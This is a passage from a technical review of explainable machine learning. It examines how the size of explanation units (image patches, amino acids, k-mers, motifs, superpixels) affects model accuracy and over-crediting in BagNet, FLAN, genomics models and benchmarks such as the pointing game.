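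A more readable version adds up one number per element and passes the total through a simple curve. Protein researchers often use such models to deal with *epistasis*, which *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* defines broadly as the dependence of a mutation's effect on its context. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* shows that applying an exponential curve to a sum is enough to produce this dependence. When the curve gets steeper, a beneficial mutation helps more in a sequence whose sum is already high, even though it always adds the same amount to the sum.

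In *Protein design using structure-based residue preferences*, a model with a separate effect for each amino acid and a non-linear step explained 78–95% of the measured effects of mutations across datasets from several proteins. Single elements were enough for an accurate model in those cases, provided it could apply a non-linear function to their summed effects. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that most earlier studies overestimated epistasis, in some cases because they hadn't accounted effectively for such non-linearity.

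A good fit doesn't prove that the elements act separately. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that a curve and specific interactions can always replace each other. Deciding which description is more meaningful requires other information, such as what is known about the protein.

Some of the interactions in the Shine–Dalgarno sequence might also disappear if the model included a curve. A single gentle curve probably wouldn't account for all of them, because positions with weak separate effects would then also have weak interactions. Positions −9 to −7 don't fit that pattern. On average, each explains only 2.6% of the variance by itself, compared with 7.3% for positions −13 to −10, but the three-way interactions involving it explain 8.4%, nearly as much as the 9.0% for positions −13 to −10.

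## Models retrained with smaller and larger units

Researchers have retrained BagNet and FLAN with units of different sizes. BagNet became more accurate with larger units, while FLAN became slightly less accurate.

### Averaging the evidence from image patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by replacing most of the 3 × 3 filters in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 1 × 1 filters. Because 1 × 1 filters don't combine information from neighbouring points, each of the network's final features depends only on a patch of q × q pixels.

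The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns those numbers into a score for every class, called the class evidence. The model then averages the evidence over all N patches:

evidence for a class = (1/N) × [ e(patch 1) + e(patch 2) + … + e(patch N) ]

The last step converts the averages into probabilities. Every patch has the same weight, 1/N, and its position in the image makes no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

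The BagNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. With 17 × 17 patches, the correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of images, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. With 33 × 33 patches, the figure rose to 87.6%, which means the model made over a third fewer errors.

Some of that gain may have come from a bigger model. A BagNet with larger patches keeps more of the 3 × 3 filters, each of which has nine times as many weights as a 1 × 1 filter. Brendel and Bethge don't separate this effect from the effect of patch size.

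Larger patches also brought BagNet's outputs closer to those of VGG-16, an ordinary network that can combine information from the whole image. The correlation between the two was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel and 0.88 with 33-pixel. Two networks can produce similar outputs in different ways, so Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 directly by covering separate parts of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the effects of covering each part add up to the effect of covering them all, as long as the parts are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, which suggests that a 33-pixel patch is large enough for most of the combinations VGG-16 uses. Deeper networks had stronger interactions over longer distances.

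### What one point on a heatmap means

BagNet's explanation is a heatmap of the evidence values before the model averages them. Each value scores the whole patch of q × q pixels around a point. A bright point therefore means that the network found evidence somewhere in that patch, but the pixel at the centre may have contributed nothing.

A square patch 9 pixels wide contains 81 pixels, one 17 pixels wide contains 289, and one 33 pixels wide contains 1,089. If all the evidence comes from a detail of 9 × 9 pixels, such as an animal's eye, irrelevant pixels make up none of the smallest patch, 72% of the middle one and 93% of the largest.

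Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, trained a BagNet with 17 × 17 patches to recognise whether a traffic scene contained a car. They wanted to find patches that the model wrongly used as evidence for a car. But a patch that mostly shows a building can get a high score because of a small piece of car at its edge, and the heatmap alone does not show which patches owe their score to a car. They therefore used pixel-level labels to reject any patch that included part of a car. The remaining patches showed things like trash cans and kerbs.

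One detail can also produce high values at several points in a heatmap. Rosenzweig and colleagues' heatmaps had 11 × 18 values for an image of 100 × 160 pixels, so neighbouring patches started about eight pixels apart. At that spacing, a pixel that isn't near the border lies in four or five patches if they are 17 pixels wide, and in about 17 if they are 33 pixels wide. When Rosenzweig and colleagues pasted a patch into a new place, the evidence from neighbouring patches also changed, because the edges of the pasted patch ran through them.

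Small differences in brightness may not mean much either. Brendel and Bethge set every value in the heatmaps of their 33-pixel model to 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. For some thresholds, accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original. The model can therefore classify most images by how many patches exceed a threshold, regardless of how far they exceed it.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether the heatmaps identify areas that matter to other networks. They masked the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels with the highest scores, about an eighth of the image, and recorded the probability each network still gave its leading class. A lower probability means the heatmap was better at finding what the network relied on. The last column gives the result for DeepLIFT, the best of the four post-hoc methods they tried.

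| Network tested | BagNet, 9-pixel patches | BagNet, 17-pixel patches | BagNet, 33-pixel patches | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.423 |

The 17-pixel heatmaps did best on all four networks, although the 33-pixel model was the more accurate classifier. We would expect this if scoring larger patches credits more irrelevant pixels. The detail responsible for a 33-pixel patch's score can lie up to 16 pixels from the centre, where an 8 × 8 mask would miss it. But the differences are small, and Brendel and Bethge give no margin of error. The test also measures which pixels affect the other networks' predictions, and BagNet may have used different ones.

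### FLAN with single amino acids

FLAN turns each unit into a vector, adds up the vectors and passes the total to a second network. Nguyen and colleagues used it to predict whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on the surface of an immune cell, binds to an *epitope*, the short piece of protein that the receptor recognises. Their data included 46,290 receptors and 192 epitopes. They treated each amino acid as a separate unit, and one shared network converted each amino acid and its position into a vector of 128 numbers.

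They measured performance by *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen binding pair above a randomly chosen non-binding pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. On receptors not in the training data, FLAN scored 0.855. Logistic regression, which only applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of its inputs, scored 0.749. TITAN, a leading network for this task, scored 0.841 or 0.867 depending on how it was trained. When the epitopes were also new, FLAN fell to 0.558, and none of the other models did much better than guessing.

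FLAN scores each unit by the length, or *norm*, of its vector, which isn't always a reliable guide to the unit's effect. In this task, a vector depends only on the amino acid and its position, so an epitope gets the same scores whichever receptor it is paired with, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2021 paper. Different receptors may well rely on different parts of the same epitope, but the scores can't show this.

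The 2021 paper also describes a version of FLAN that was first trained on separate collections of receptor and epitope sequences. Its ROC-AUC was almost the same (0.858, compared with 0.862 without the extra training), but its explanations were very different. The original version gave high scores to the whole epitope, while the new one concentrated on a few positions and gave high scores to the amino acids methionine and tryptophan almost wherever they appeared.

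Nguyen and colleagues compared the norms with another estimate of importance, made by keeping the whole receptor but only one position of the epitope. On this measure, many positions with high norms seemed irrelevant to the prediction. They took this as evidence that the second network is highly non-linear, and concluded that keeping one position at a time is a poor way to estimate a position's effect. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether the norms are any better.

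### FLAN with 3-mers

The explanations with single amino acids were dense, with substantial scores at many positions. In the 2023 article, Nguyen and colleagues first tried to fix this by adding a penalty during training that pushed the scores towards zero. This made the explanations sparser but reduced performance.

A single amino acid may be too small a unit to explain why two proteins bind, so they then retrained FLAN with 3-mers as units. The explanation became much sparser and accuracy fell slightly. The article gives the figures for both changes only in its supplement. The ROC-AUC of the original model varied by about 0.006, so a very small drop could be due to chance.

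Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the 3-mer model needed more data. There are 20 amino acids but 20³, or 8,000, possible 3-mers, so the model has many more kinds of unit to learn.

Using 3-mers instead of single amino acids spreads the data thinly. If all 46,290 receptors have an amino acid at a particular position, each of the 20 amino acids occurs there about 2,300 times on average, but each of the 8,000 possible 3-mers occurs only about six times. The shortage is worse for the epitopes, since 192 epitopes can't have more than 192 different 3-mers at any one position. In real sequences some 3-mers are much more common than others, so the training data will contain a few of them many times and most of them not at all.

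### Why larger units helped BagNet and not FLAN

The amount of data may be part of the explanation. ImageNet has more than a million training images, each containing hundreds of overlapping patches, so BagNet could learn from far more examples than FLAN could.

But the number of possible units can't be the whole problem, because there are far more possible 33 × 33 patches than 3-mers. It also matters whether a model can apply what it learns about one unit to similar ones. BagNet scores each patch with small filters that it uses everywhere, so two patches that differ in only a few pixels will usually get similar scores. If a model treats the 3-mers AVG and AVL as two unrelated symbols, nothing it learns about the first helps with the second. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation makes most sense if their 3-mer model worked this way. A model that builds the vector for a 3-mer from its three amino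 acids might lose less accuracy.

BagNet also had more to gain from larger units than FLAN, because it only averages the evidence from its patches, so two details that matter in combination have to fit into the same patch. FLAN's second network can combine single amino acids after the sum, so 3-mers may add little that it couldn't already represent. On several image and text datasets in the 2021 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained FLAN to 100% accuracy on the training data, but it did less well on new data. This suggests that FLAN's main difficulty is learning patterns that generalise, which a larger vocabulary makes harder.

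Neither study varies these factors one at a time. Training FLAN on increasing amounts of the receptor data would test the first explanation. If it is right, the 3-mer model should catch up as the data grow. Making the second network linear would test whether that network explains the difference. Without a non-linear step, FLAN would have to find combinations of amino acids inside its units, as BagNet does, so 3-mers should help it more.

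### A shorter list can cover just as many irrelevant elements

An explanation can list fewer units without leaving out any irrelevant elements, so the sparser explanation from the 3-mer model is not necessarily more precise. Suppose a model depends on four amino acids that lie far apart in a protein. The table compares explanations that each include all four.

| What the explanation highlights | Units listed | Amino acids covered | Irrelevant amino acids |
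|---|---|---|---|
| The four amino acids only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The four and eight others | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Four separate 3-mers, each with one of the four | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Every overlapping 3-mer that contains one of the four | 12 | 20 | 16 |

Replacing the twelve single amino acids in the second row with the four 3-mers in the third cuts the list by two thirds, but the reader still sees eight irrelevant amino acids. To compare the sparsity of explanations that use different units, we must count the elements they cover. To judge their precision, we must also know which of those elements affect the output. Nguyen and colleagues' article doesn't describe any test of the individual amino acids inside the high-scoring 3-mers.

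They did run into over-crediting with images. One of the metrics in their 2021 paper needed a score for every pixel, but FLAN scored only patches, so they gave each pixel the score of its patch. They acknowledge that "certain pixels may not actually have any influence".

The metric, *non-sensitivity*, rises when an explanation credits elements that have no influence or gives no credit to elements that do, so lower values are better. On images of handwritten digits, FLAN scored 483, compared with 1.83 for Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that scores pixels separately. On photographs of birds, FLAN scored 1,886 and Integrated Gradients scored 5.4.

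Nguyen and colleagues attribute FLAN's poor results on images to the patches, but patches can't be the only cause. FLAN also did worse than Integrated Gradients on the receptor data (52.9 against 25.2), where each unit was a single amino acid. Small units don't guarantee a good result on this metric either. Saliency, a simpler method that scores pixels, did far worse than FLAN on the bird photographs.

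A test in the 2023 article is more favourable to FLAN. Nguyen and colleagues trained FLAN to recognise skin diseases in images of 28 × 28 pixels, divided into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. Removing the patches with the highest norms lowered accuracy more than removing the patches that post-hoc methods ranked highest, so FLAN's scores were better at ranking whole patches. However, each removal took out all 16 pixels in a patch, so the test would have given the same result if only one pixel in each patch had mattered.

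### Patch size in X-rays, bark and retinal scans

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) applies a network to separate patches of a chest X-ray and compares patches 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide on images of 512 × 512 pixels. For pneumonia, ROC-AUC rose from 0.815 with the smallest patches to 0.906 with the largest. For support devices, a label for medical equipment visible in the image, ROC-AUC stayed between 0.966 and 0.971 at every size.

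A device such as a pacemaker may be easy to recognise from a small piece, while signs of pneumonia may be harder to judge without the surrounding tissue. Larger patches add almost no accuracy when the task is to find devices, so the smallest patches are the better choice for explaining those predictions.

The choice of patch size is harder for pneumonia. A 256-pixel patch covers a quarter of the X-ray, 16 times the area of a 64-pixel patch. If the signs of disease fit into one small patch, the other 15/16 of the large patch is irrelevant. The comparison consists of ROC-AUC values and a warning that larger patches make the heatmap cover a larger area. It shows how much accuracy larger patches add, but not how often the coarser heatmap highlights healthy tissue.

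Changing the size of non-overlapping patches also changes their number. The X-rays contain 64 small patches but only four large ones, so an apparent effect of patch size could partly be an effect of having fewer patches. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) separates the two effects. With the patch size fixed at 224 pixels, cutting the number of patches per image from 256 to 4 lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 88.8%. Accuracy rose when the patches became larger, even though there were fewer of them, so the gain from what each larger patch contained must have outweighed the loss from having fewer patches.

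Accuracy fell, however, when the model received the entire photograph as a single unit, and the best size was in the middle to upper part of the range. The paper attributes the fall to having too few patches. As with FLAN, larger units eventually stopped helping, although the cause appears to be different. These comparisons measure accuracy and don't test whether the model used all of the bark in a patch.

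*This actually looks like that* (2024) compares two models that classify retinal images by their similarity to *prototypes*, which are image parts learned during training. In ProtoPNet, each feature can draw on a large area, and the most important prototypes covered almost the entire retina. The paper describes these explanations as uninformative. Proto-BagNet, which combines prototypes with BagNet's small patches, highlighted small areas instead. This supports using small units in a task where the signs of disease are small, but the models also differ in ways other than patch size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of granularity.

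### Choosing the length of a motif

Researchers who model biological sequences make the same choice when they set the length of the motifs. *Inherently interpretable position-aware convolutional motif kernel networks for biological sequencing data* (Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer, 2023) presents a network that compares each stretch of k letters, and its position, with learned motifs. All the layers after this comparison are linear, which makes it easier to trace a prediction back to positions in the sequence.

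Ditz and colleagues set k to 1 for predicting whether HIV is resistant to a drug, based on existing biological knowledge. The model's average accuracy was 0.92, 0.89 and 0.91 for three classes of drugs, equal to or better than that of the five other models they tested. For the same three classes, nine, eight and seven of its ten highest-ranked positions were known sites of resistance mutations. Single amino acids were therefore enough for an accurate model here, and using them avoided crediting irrelevant neighbours in the same motif. They didn't retrain this model with longer motifs, so we can't tell whether those would have made it more accurate.

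In a second task, the model had to recognise splice sites, the places where a cell cuts RNA and joins the remaining pieces. Ditz and colleagues tried several combinations of settings, including the motif length, and kept the one that performed best in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on parts of the training data that it wasn't trained on. The tuned model did well on the final tests, but the article doesn't report how performance changed with motif length.

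Choosing k this way can lead to motifs that are longer than necessary. If a six-letter motif predicts as well as a four-letter one, the search may select the longer motif even if two of its letters don't affect the prediction. A researcher who wants a precise explanation could instead choose the shortest motif whose performance is close to the best.

Ditz and colleagues also tested the network on 1,000 artificial DNA sequences, in which they had planted one five-letter motif for each of two classes. The network recovered both motifs closely, but its motif length was set to five, so the unit had no room for irrelevant neighbours. The same test with a length of eight would have shown whether the network learns to ignore the three extra letters or includes them in the motif.

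## Tests against known motifs and known objects

Ditz and colleagues could check the motifs their network learned because they had planted the correct motifs in the data. Other researchers have planted patterns in artificial DNA and graphs, or compared explanations with known binding sites and with outlines of objects in photographs. Whether these comparisons can reveal over-crediting depends on how the researchers measure agreement.

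### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose a DNA sequence contains a known binding site of six letters, and an explanation highlights some of the sequence's letters. *Precision* is the share of the highlighted letters that belong to the site. *Recall* is the share of the site's letters that the explanation highlights. A common measure of *overlap* divides the number of letters in both the site and the highlighted part by the number in at least one of them.

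| What the explanation highlights | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single letters, all in the site | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| A 6-letter unit that covers four letters of the site | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| A 12-letter unit that contains the whole site | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A 24-letter unit that contains the whole site | 25% | 100% | 25% |

Replacing the four single letters with the 12-letter unit raises recall from 67% to 100% but halves precision. Once a unit contains the whole site, making it longer lowers precision without changing recall. If the site is also the core, the share of irrelevant letters is (k − c)/k, and precision is 1 minus that share.

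Overlap falls as well, but it also falls when an explanation misses part of the site. The second and third rows have the same overlap, even though the 6-letter unit misses two letters of the site and the 12-letter unit misses none. We therefore need precision, or a similar measure, to tell whether an explanation credits too many letters.

### The best window in a DNA sequence

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, argue that genomics researchers rarely test their explanations systematically. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers and found that 86% relied on a single explanation method and nearly half judged the results by eye. Most papers presented only one to three examples in which the explanation agreed with known biology.

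For their own test, Zhou and colleagues assembled more than 88,000 sequences with known binding sites for five proteins. They trained three DNA models to predict whether each protein binds, and used five post-hoc methods to score every letter. For each site, they took the stretch of the same length with the highest total score and measured how much of it overlapped the site. A result of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no shared letters. The table gives the results for one of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3.

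| Protein | Why they chose it | Model's accuracy | Overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95.0% | Medians above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | 88.5% | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif of about six letters | 94.1% | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4, near 0 for one method |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | 87.2% | Near 0 for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | 85.3% | Near 0 for most sequences |

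Zhou and colleagues included MAX as an easy case where any valid method should succeed, so the low scores on MAX are a bad sign. The GATA1 results also show that a model can predict binding very accurately even when the explanations of its predictions mostly miss the binding site.

But this test is poor at detecting over-crediting, because the window is always as long as the site. An explanation could give high scores to a much longer stretch, and the letters outside the best window would not count against it. In the earlier example with overlapping six-letter windows, two thirds of the credit went to irrelevant letters, but the explanation would still get a perfect 1 because the two letters with the highest total were exactly the core.

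A single large unit does worse, because all its letters have the same score and several windows tie. If a six-letter site lies in the middle of a 12-letter unit, seven different six-letter windows share the highest total. Picking the first one gives an overlap of 0.5, while picking one at random gives 0.71 on average. The penalty for the oversized unit depends on how the test breaks ties. Measuring the share of the total score inside the site would avoid this problem and also count the misplaced credit in the overlapping windows.

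### Finding the motifs without the rule

Artificial DNA allows a stricter test, because the researcher knows every letter of each planted motif and the rule that determines the label. *Beyond Motif Localization* uses data generated by rules about the order of motifs, the spacing between them and their logical combinations. It tests whether five attribution methods find the motifs, and uses a *Grammar Satisfiability Score* to measure whether their positive and negative scores are consistent with the logic of the rule.

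The methods could find motifs well and still do poorly on the logic when a rule required several motifs together or when a motif's effect depended on its context.

This can happen with Shapley values. Suppose a sequence contains two motifs, A and B. Under one rule, the label is positive only if both are present. Under another, either is enough. Under the first rule, each motif has a Shapley value of ½, like the G and the C in the toy model. Under the second, whichever motif is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each again has a value of ½. An explanation with these scores finds both motifs perfectly, but the reader can't tell which rule the model learned. If we hide only A, the output drops to 0 under the first rule but stays at 1 under the second.

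Neither measure necessarily tests for over-crediting. According to the study, evaluations typically focus on whether the letters of a motif get high scores, which measures recall. An explanation that scores the neighbouring letters just as highly can pass. Checking the logic between motifs also doesn't show whether each letter within a motif matters. However, researchers who use artificial DNA know the exact position of every planted letter, so they could easily report precision too.

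### Counting whole motifs

Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, did report precision, but counted motifs instead of letters. Their network, ARGMINN, has a first layer of filters that each learn one motif. During training, one penalty discourages two filters from responding to the same part of a sequence, and another pushes each filter's weights towards zero. Later layers learn how the motifs combine.

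They compared ARGMINN with a standard network and with ExplaiNN, an earlier interpretable network that adds up separate motif scores. They also used MoDISco, a program that collects high-scoring stretches from post-hoc explanations and groups similar ones into motifs. They called a motif *extraneous* if it didn't match any motif known to be relevant to the task. The table gives the total number of extraneous motifs across datasets.

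| Data | ARGMINN | Standard network | ExplaiNN | MoDISco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six simulated datasets | 0 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Five experimental datasets | 9 | 12 | 12 | 99 |

Tseng and colleagues write that ARGMINN consistently found the fewest extraneous motifs. It did on the simulated data, but on two of the experimental datasets another network found fewer. The comparison with MoDISco is also uneven, because the three networks could return at most 8 or 20 motifs, depending on their number of filters. On one dataset where the networks had 8 filters, MoDISco returned 17 extraneous motifs, more than twice as many as any of the networks could have returned.

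An extraneous motif is a whole pattern that shouldn't be there, whereas over-crediting means giving credit to irrelevant letters within a pattern that belongs there. For example, the GATA motif is six letters long, and the filters in the GATA simulation were ten letters long. A filter that learned GATA plus four irrelevant letters would count as one correct motif if the matching program still recognised it. MoDISco normally returns longer motifs, but Tseng and colleagues trimmed them to the length of the filters. This made the comparison fairer but removed most of the difference in length that a test for over-crediting would need to measure.

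They then tested whether each method could find individual *motif instances*, the places where a motif occurs in a sequence. For MoDISco, they used a separate program to search the sequences for its motifs. Precision was the share of reported instances that overlapped a true one, and recall was the share of true instances that overlapped a reported one.

| Dataset | ARGMINN precision | ARGMINN recall | MoDISco precision | MoDISco recall |
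|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAL/GATA, simulated | 0.939 | 0.703 | 0.857 | 0.532 |
| JUND/TEAD, simulated | 1.000 | 0.588 | 0.980 | 0.785 |
| CTCF, experimental | 0.291 | 0.038 | 0.399 | 0.028 |
| FOXA1, experimental | 0.190 | 0.016 | 0.153 | 0.021 |

ARGMINN had higher precision than MoDISco on all six simulated datasets, but higher recall on only three. Both methods did far worse on experimental data. The test's design partly explains the very low recall. Tseng and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most confident instances, and they counted every known protein footprint in the same cell type as a true instance, even though some may belong to proteins other than the one in the experiment.

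These figures can't reveal over-crediting, because any overlap makes an instance correct. A reported instance of 15 letters counts in full even if it shares only one letter with the true site. The rule also favours longer units, because a reported instance of w letters can overlap a true site of m letters in m + w − 1 positions. For a six-letter site, that gives 11 positions if the reported instance has six letters and 20 if it has 15. The longer unit therefore has almost twice as many chances to overlap the site by luck, which can raise both precision and recall. If we counted letters instead, the precision of the 15-letter instance would be at most 6/15, or 40%.

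### Pointing at an object

In the *pointing game*, a common test for image explanations, an explanation scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses this and other tests to compare explanations of ViT-B/16, an image classifier that divides each photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The rectangular boxes that often serve as annotations can make a benchmark's correct answer too large, because a box also contains background and an explanation would get credit for highlighting it. The paper avoids this by using 565 test photographs with exact outlines of the objects.

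KernelSHAP had the best result in the pointing game. In this test, it estimated Shapley values for 80 superpixels per image and gave every pixel in a superpixel the same score. LRP-γ traces the model's output back through the network's layers to individual pixels. RG, the paper's own method, is related to LRP-γ, and RG+Eq averages RG's results over 50 transformed versions of the image.

| Method | Pointing game | Share of credit on the object |
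|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.565 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.644 |
| RG+Eq | 0.855 | 0.698 |
| RG | 0.825 | 0.711 |

Among these four methods, the better a method did in the pointing game, the less of its credit fell on the object. A plain gradient map did badly on both measures, so this pattern doesn't hold for every method.

KernelSHAP benefits from the way the test handles ties. In these 224 × 224 pixel images, a superpixel contains about 627 pixels on average, and all the pixels in the top-scoring superpixel share the highest score. The test counts a hit if any of these pixels lies on the object. A method that scores pixels separately usually has a single highest-scoring pixel, and misses if that pixel is just outside the object's outline.

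The paper therefore repeats the test with a stricter rule, drawing one pixel at random from the highest-scoring region and checking only that pixel. Under this rule, KernelSHAP fell below RG+Eq. LRP-γ became the best of the existing methods, and RG+Eq was not significantly worse.

The random draw turns the pointing game into a measure of precision. If half of the top superpixel lies on the object, the superpixel scores 1 under the original rule but ½ on average under the random draw. If only one of the superpixel's 627 pixels lies on the object, the original score is still 1, but the average under the random draw falls to 1/627. The random draw can therefore reveal when background pixels get credit because they share a superpixel with part of the object.

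A test against a known object can't detect irrelevant pixels on the object itself. If the model recognises a dog by its ear, a superpixel that covers the dog's entire head still gets a perfect score.

The results for ResNet-50 look similar. KernelSHAP and LIME, which both scored superpixels, had the two highest pointing-game scores, 0.965 and 0.926. But only about 56% and 55% of their credit fell on the object, compared with 71% for LRP-γ.

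Researchers could also average every map over the same grid before looking for its maximum. With a 16 × 16 grid, each square would cover 14 × 14 pixels, and the maximum for every method would be among the same 256 squares. This would make the comparison fairer, although a large superpixel could still fill several squares and create a tie. Averaging would also remove the differences within each square, so the test couldn't show whether a method credits irrelevant pixels there.

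### When the right answer is a motif

Some benchmarks use a whole motif as the correct answer, which favours explanations with motif-sized units. This is clearest in graphs, which consist of nodes connected by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Here the elements are the edges, and a motif is a recurring pattern such as a ring.

In *MotifExplainer*, Yu and Gao (2022) argue that methods that select single edges ignore how those edges interact. Their method treats each ring in a graph as one unit, merges rings that share more than two nodes, and treats each remaining edge as its own unit. It then learns a weight for each unit and includes the units whose weights exceed a threshold in the explanation. Yu and Gao report that this produced better explanations than earlier methods, most of which selected single edges or nodes.

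The BA-2Motif dataset contains 1,000 artificial graphs. Each is a random tree of 20 nodes with a five-node pattern attached, either a ring or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top). The model has to predict which pattern is present, and the benchmark treats the pattern's edges as the correct explanation.

A graph with a house has 26 edges, six of which belong to the house. If an explanation can be any six edges, there are 230,230 possible answers, and only one is completely correct. Yu and Gao's units reduce the choice to 21. The ring around the outside of the house shares more than two nodes with both the square and the triangle, so their rule merges all three into one unit, and each of the other 20 edges is a separate unit. The merged unit is exactly the right answer, so a program that always picked the largest unit would get a perfect score without running the model.

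The benchmark can give a higher score to the less accurate explanation. Suppose the model distinguishes houses from rings only by whether the graph contains the triangle. An explanation that selects the triangle's three edges describes the model correctly, but its recall is only 50%, because the benchmark counts all six edges of the house as the correct answer. An explanation that selects the whole house gets perfect precision and recall, even though three of those edges don't affect the model's prediction.

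Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs*, tested whether explanations rank whole motifs correctly. They added six motifs of ten edges each to random graphs with 100 nodes, and varied how well each motif predicted the graph's class. They trained a model on these graphs and calculated Shapley-based scores for the motifs. The motif with no connection to the class had an average score of 0.0009, and the most predictive motif had 0.0263. The other four motifs had positive or negative scores depending on which class they predicted, and the scores were larger in absolute value for more predictive motifs.

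This is good evidence that the method can rank motifs, but it doesn't show that the model used all ten edges of any of them. Because the edges of a motif were added together, a model could often detect the motif from a few of them. Using more edges would make false matches with random edges less likely, but the model might not need every one.

### When the model relies on something else

An annotation marks the motif or object that matters in reality, but the model may have learned to rely on something else. For example, SP1 binds in regions with many Gs and Cs, so a model could predict binding from the overall share of these letters without recognising the binding site. A correct explanation of that model would spread credit over much of the sequence, so its overlap with the binding site would be close to zero.

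Zhou and colleagues suggest that sequence composition distorted the explanations for SP1 and TBP. Overlap alone can't show whether the explanations failed or the model used composition. The team also hid letters from highest score to lowest and recorded how quickly the predicted probability of binding fell. For SP1 and TBP, it stayed high whichever method ranked the letters. They conclude that none of the methods reliably found what the model relied on. However, a model that relied on composition could produce the same result, because no small group of letters would matter much.

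An explanation can also match an annotation for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. *Beyond Motif Localization* reports that the maps kept their structure as the model's parameters were progressively randomised. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the maps that the standard version of RG produced for a fully randomised ViT-B/16 still had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with those for the trained model. Some of the structure in these maps must therefore come from the image or the network's design.

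RG's temperature setting controls how widely it spreads credit. The paper varies this setting and compares the maps' agreement with the outlines against their results on *pixel flipping*, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how much of the model's output remains. A lower pixel-flipping result means that the map more accurately ranked the pixels that influence the prediction.

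| Temperature | Share of credit on the object | Pixel flipping, first 20% of removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.723 | 7.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 6.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.461 | 7.42 |

The map with the most credit on the object had the worst pixel-flipping result. The best result came at a temperature of 0.7, where 44% of the credit fell outside the object. Pixel flipping is an imperfect test, since removing pixels from a photograph may make the model's output unreliable. But the paper notes that sharper maps can leave out background that the network uses. Some background pixels that seem over-credited when judged by the object's outline may therefore deserve their credit.

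## Explaining an existing model with words, sentences or image regions

Larger units can improve a post-hoc explanation, though they can't make the model more accurate. They require fewer runs of the model, give less noisy estimates and can keep the altered inputs closer to the model's training data.

### Fewer runs and clearer effects

Each run of the model on an altered input is a *query*. LIME and KernelSHAP hide many random combinations of units and then fit a linear model to the outputs. The linear model has one number for each unit's effect, so using more units means estimating more effects.

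Queries can take a long time. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) reports that an explanation with 512 combinations of words takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds for models that return a probability for each possible answer in a single pass. The same explanation takes 4 to 41 minutes for a model that has to write out its answer.

Larger units can also make effects easier to detect. Suppose we run 300 queries, each hiding a random half of an image's units, and estimate a unit's effect by comparing the average output with and without it. If everything else makes the output vary with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a standard error of 2/√300, or about 0.12. A region with an effect of 1 is easy to detect, but if that effect comes equally from 100 pixels, each contributes only 0.01, which is far too little to detect.

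If a single pixel produces the whole effect, scoring its region gives no stronger signal than scoring the pixel. There are still fewer irrelevant regions than irrelevant pixels that could look important by chance. The highest estimate would typically be about 0.27 among 60 irrelevant regions and about 0.44 among 10,000 irrelevant pixels. Larger units therefore help most when many neighbouring elements matter, which is also when they over-credit irrelevant elements the least.

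### How many queries an explanation needs

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, use information theory to ask how small units can get before a fixed number of queries becomes too few. They compare the explanation to a message and each query to one use of a noisy communication line. If m of an image's d regions matter, and every set of m regions is equally likely, identifying the right set takes

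log₂(d choose m) bits

where "d choose m" is the number of possible sets. Each query supplies a limited amount of information. For a linear model with random noise, the limit is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance), which comes to 1 bit if the signal's variance is three times the noise's.

Their main theorem is that if an explanation needs more bits per query than the queries can supply, the chance of finding exactly the right set falls to zero as the problem grows, whatever method processes the outputs. For any fixed budget, exact explanations therefore become unreliable above a critical number of regions.

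The table gives the number of bits for three levels of detail, calculated from their formula.

| Regions | Bits if 3 regions matter | Bits if 5% of regions matter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 15 |
| 300 | 22 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 2,858 |

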